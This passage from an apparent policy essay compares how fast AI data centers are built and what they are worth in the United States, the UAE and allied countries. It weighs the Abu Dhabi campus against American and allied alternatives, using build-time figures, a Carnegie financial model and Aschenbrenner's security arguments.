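|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | 147 MW | 13 months, or about 16 by Epoch AI's estimate |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon and Anthropic) | Nearly 500 MW | Within 18 months |
| Abu Dhabi, first phase | 200 MW | Not known to be open after more than 18 months |

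The table's starting points differ slightly. For Abu Dhabi, the count starts on 16 May 2025, when Patel and colleagues wrote that builders had already broken ground. War and the wait for chip licenses may explain some of the delay there, but both are risks of building in the UAE. By November 2026, New Carlisle, Abilene and Colossus 2 together had about 2.8 GW, more than half the capacity planned for the finished Abu Dhabi campus.

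These are among the fastest American projects. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical 100 MW data center takes 24 months to go from approval to running chips in the United States and 22 months in the UAE, not counting any delays from the war.

Their financial model also shows why those months matter so much. A 100 MW data center in the United States is worth about $10 billion over its life, and these changes would reduce that value:

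| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| The state withdraws its tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |

A data center's electricity costs much less than its chips. In the model, electricity comes to under 5 percent of annual revenue, so the Gulf's cheap power is worth much less to a company than opening early.

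In the model, the UAE has an advantage of about 3.5 percent over the United States, or roughly $350 million for each 100 MW, but the ranking depends on when American projects open. The United States would come out ahead if they opened nine months sooner, and would fall to fifth of the ten countries studied, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, if they opened a year later. A year's delay is a reasonable guess at the effect of widespread local bans.

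The war has probably erased the UAE's lead. In a short-war scenario, with a six-month delay and somewhat higher costs, returns in the UAE fall 1.7 percent below those in the United States, compared with 7.8 percent in a long-war scenario. Fighting resumed in July, so events now look closer to the long-war scenario. The war also disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which handle construction materials, and made it harder to attract skilled workers.

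Even the long-war scenario may understate the UAE's costs. It assumes that war insurance costs 1 percent of the investment each year. One estimate in the Carnegie report put the price in the Gulf after the war began at $5 million for $100 million of cover, a rate of 5 percent and 19 times the earlier price. Insuring the whole first gigawatt at that rate would cost about $1.9 billion a year, though the price may have fallen since and an owner might insure only part of a site.

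The United States may compare less favorably for sites of several gigawatts, where the UAE's control over its utilities should help most. No American site has reached 2 GW, and no one has built a 5 GW site.

### Whether Gulf capacity is additional

Defenders of the agreements argue that data centers in the Gulf add to what America can build at home. Patel and colleagues thought the deals would strengthen American access to compute because the Gulf had power available when American grids were reaching their limits.

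They are right if power is scarcer than chips. Suppose chipmakers produce enough chips in a year to fill *C* gigawatts of data centers, American sites have power for *P* gigawatts, and Gulf sites have power for *G*. Ignoring other countries, the Gulf adds

min(*C*, *P* + *G*) − min(*C*, *P*)

gigawatts of working compute. With chips for 20 GW and American power for 15, a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi adds a full gigawatt, because its chips would otherwise have had no power. With American power for 25, it adds nothing, and every chip in Abu Dhabi is one that an American site could have used.

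The evidence on whether power or chips are scarcer is mixed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview quoted by Phillips-Robins and colleagues that power was his company's biggest issue. But Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, and data center builders usually take delivery of chips near the end of construction, so there are probably few large stocks of unused chips. If so, most chips sent to Abu Dhabi this year would otherwise have gone to sites elsewhere. Over several years, Gulf orders could lead chipmakers to expand production, and more of the Gulf's computing capacity would then add to the global total.

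The two sides also count compute differently. If Microsoft installs chips in Abu Dhabi instead of Texas, American companies still have the same amount of compute, so the defenders see no loss. Aschenbrenner would see a loss, because an Emirati ruler could reach the chips.

In either case, the campus is too small to decide a race. Even if all 5 GW were additional, they would make up at most 5 percent of the world's AI power in 2030, by Epoch AI's estimate. The world's compute grows by 5 percent in about two weeks if it keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, and in less than four weeks if it only doubles each year. Losing a gigawatt there would affect a company that had counted on it much more than it would affect the United States.

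The UAE's promise to match the campus with investment in American data centers changes less than it seems to. An Emirati-funded data center joins the same queues as any other, and if someone else would have paid for the site anyway, the Emirati money adds no compute. The money is most likely to help the smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips. Patel and colleagues counted more than 150 of these, many with such weak credit that one rise in interest rates could end a project.

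Washington could get more from the promise by asking the UAE to pay for power plants, transmission lines or transformer factories in America. These would relieve an actual shortage and would still be useful if demand for AI were disappointing.

### The allied option

Aschenbrenner allowed for clusters in close democratic allies but said little about where they might go. *The Compute Coalition* develops that idea. It agrees with him that democracies should lead in AI, but argues that America can't build all the infrastructure alone. It still supports working with the Gulf states, but without depending on them.

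They propose a loose network without a treaty or central body. Each member would first speed up construction at home. It could give faster reviews to data centers that bring clean power or agree to use less power at peak times, and charge developers for a place in the grid queue. Industry insiders told them that two-thirds of requests for power vanish when developers have to pay. Members would then approve one another's investments faster, work together on scarce materials such as critical minerals, and share research on AI safety and security.

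Part of the case for including allies is scale. The Gulf states generated about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States and 1,900 in India. The Gulf could supply the 44 terawatt-hours that a 5 GW campus would use running all year, but 100 GW would use more than the region's entire output. The allies also have money, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's.

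Some of the other reasons are less relevant to the 2024 argument. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that self-driving cars and factory robots may need a data center nearby, and that many countries require companies to process some data locally. These are good reasons for Japan or Germany to have inference sites, but they don't show that the United States lacks room for the few clusters that might train AGI, which were Aschenbrenner's main concern.

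US allies have far less AI computing power than the United States. As of May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States, while the European Union had less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute. The major AI data centers publicly reported in Europe appear to have less combined computing power than New Carlisle. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major AI data centers that were publicly known to be operating.

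Most allies also build slowly. A typical large data center takes 34 months in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. One South Korean transmission line is eight years late. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for large AI "gigafactories", and a year later nobody had started building one. A company that loses 5.5 percent of a site's value with each year of delay would find Germany a poor substitute for Abu Dhabi and an even worse one for Texas.

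Finland and Canada are better candidates, and both come close behind the United States in the Carnegie model. Finland has fast permitting and plenty of wind power, and Canada has hydroelectric dams. Neither is within range of cheap Iranian drones. A few gigawatts of data centers there could replace the Abu Dhabi campus at a modest cost, if the two countries' grids can supply that much power to a handful of sites.

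Building in allied countries would also give host governments influence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues offer allies a "seat at the AI governance table" as a reason to join, which is much the same influence that Aschenbrenner didn't want Gulf rulers to have. He could consistently accept this, since he objected only to sharing influence with dictators. But Americans would have to get used to Canadian or Finnish conditions on their clusters.

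Gulf money could still help fund data centers in the United States and allied countries. MGX is backing an AI data center venture in France worth more than $30 billion. The UAE gets a financial return, but the chips stay in a democracy, so Aschenbrenner's worries about theft and seizure by the host would mostly not apply.

Politics may be the hardest obstacle. Allied governments doubt that Washington is reliable, and the Trump administration has paid more attention to the Gulf than to them on data centers. Its Pax Silica initiative, which brings partner countries together to secure the AI supply chain, is a start, but so far it offers little help with building clusters. Trump's threatened tax on data centers abroad would also discourage building in allied countries, unless he exempted them.
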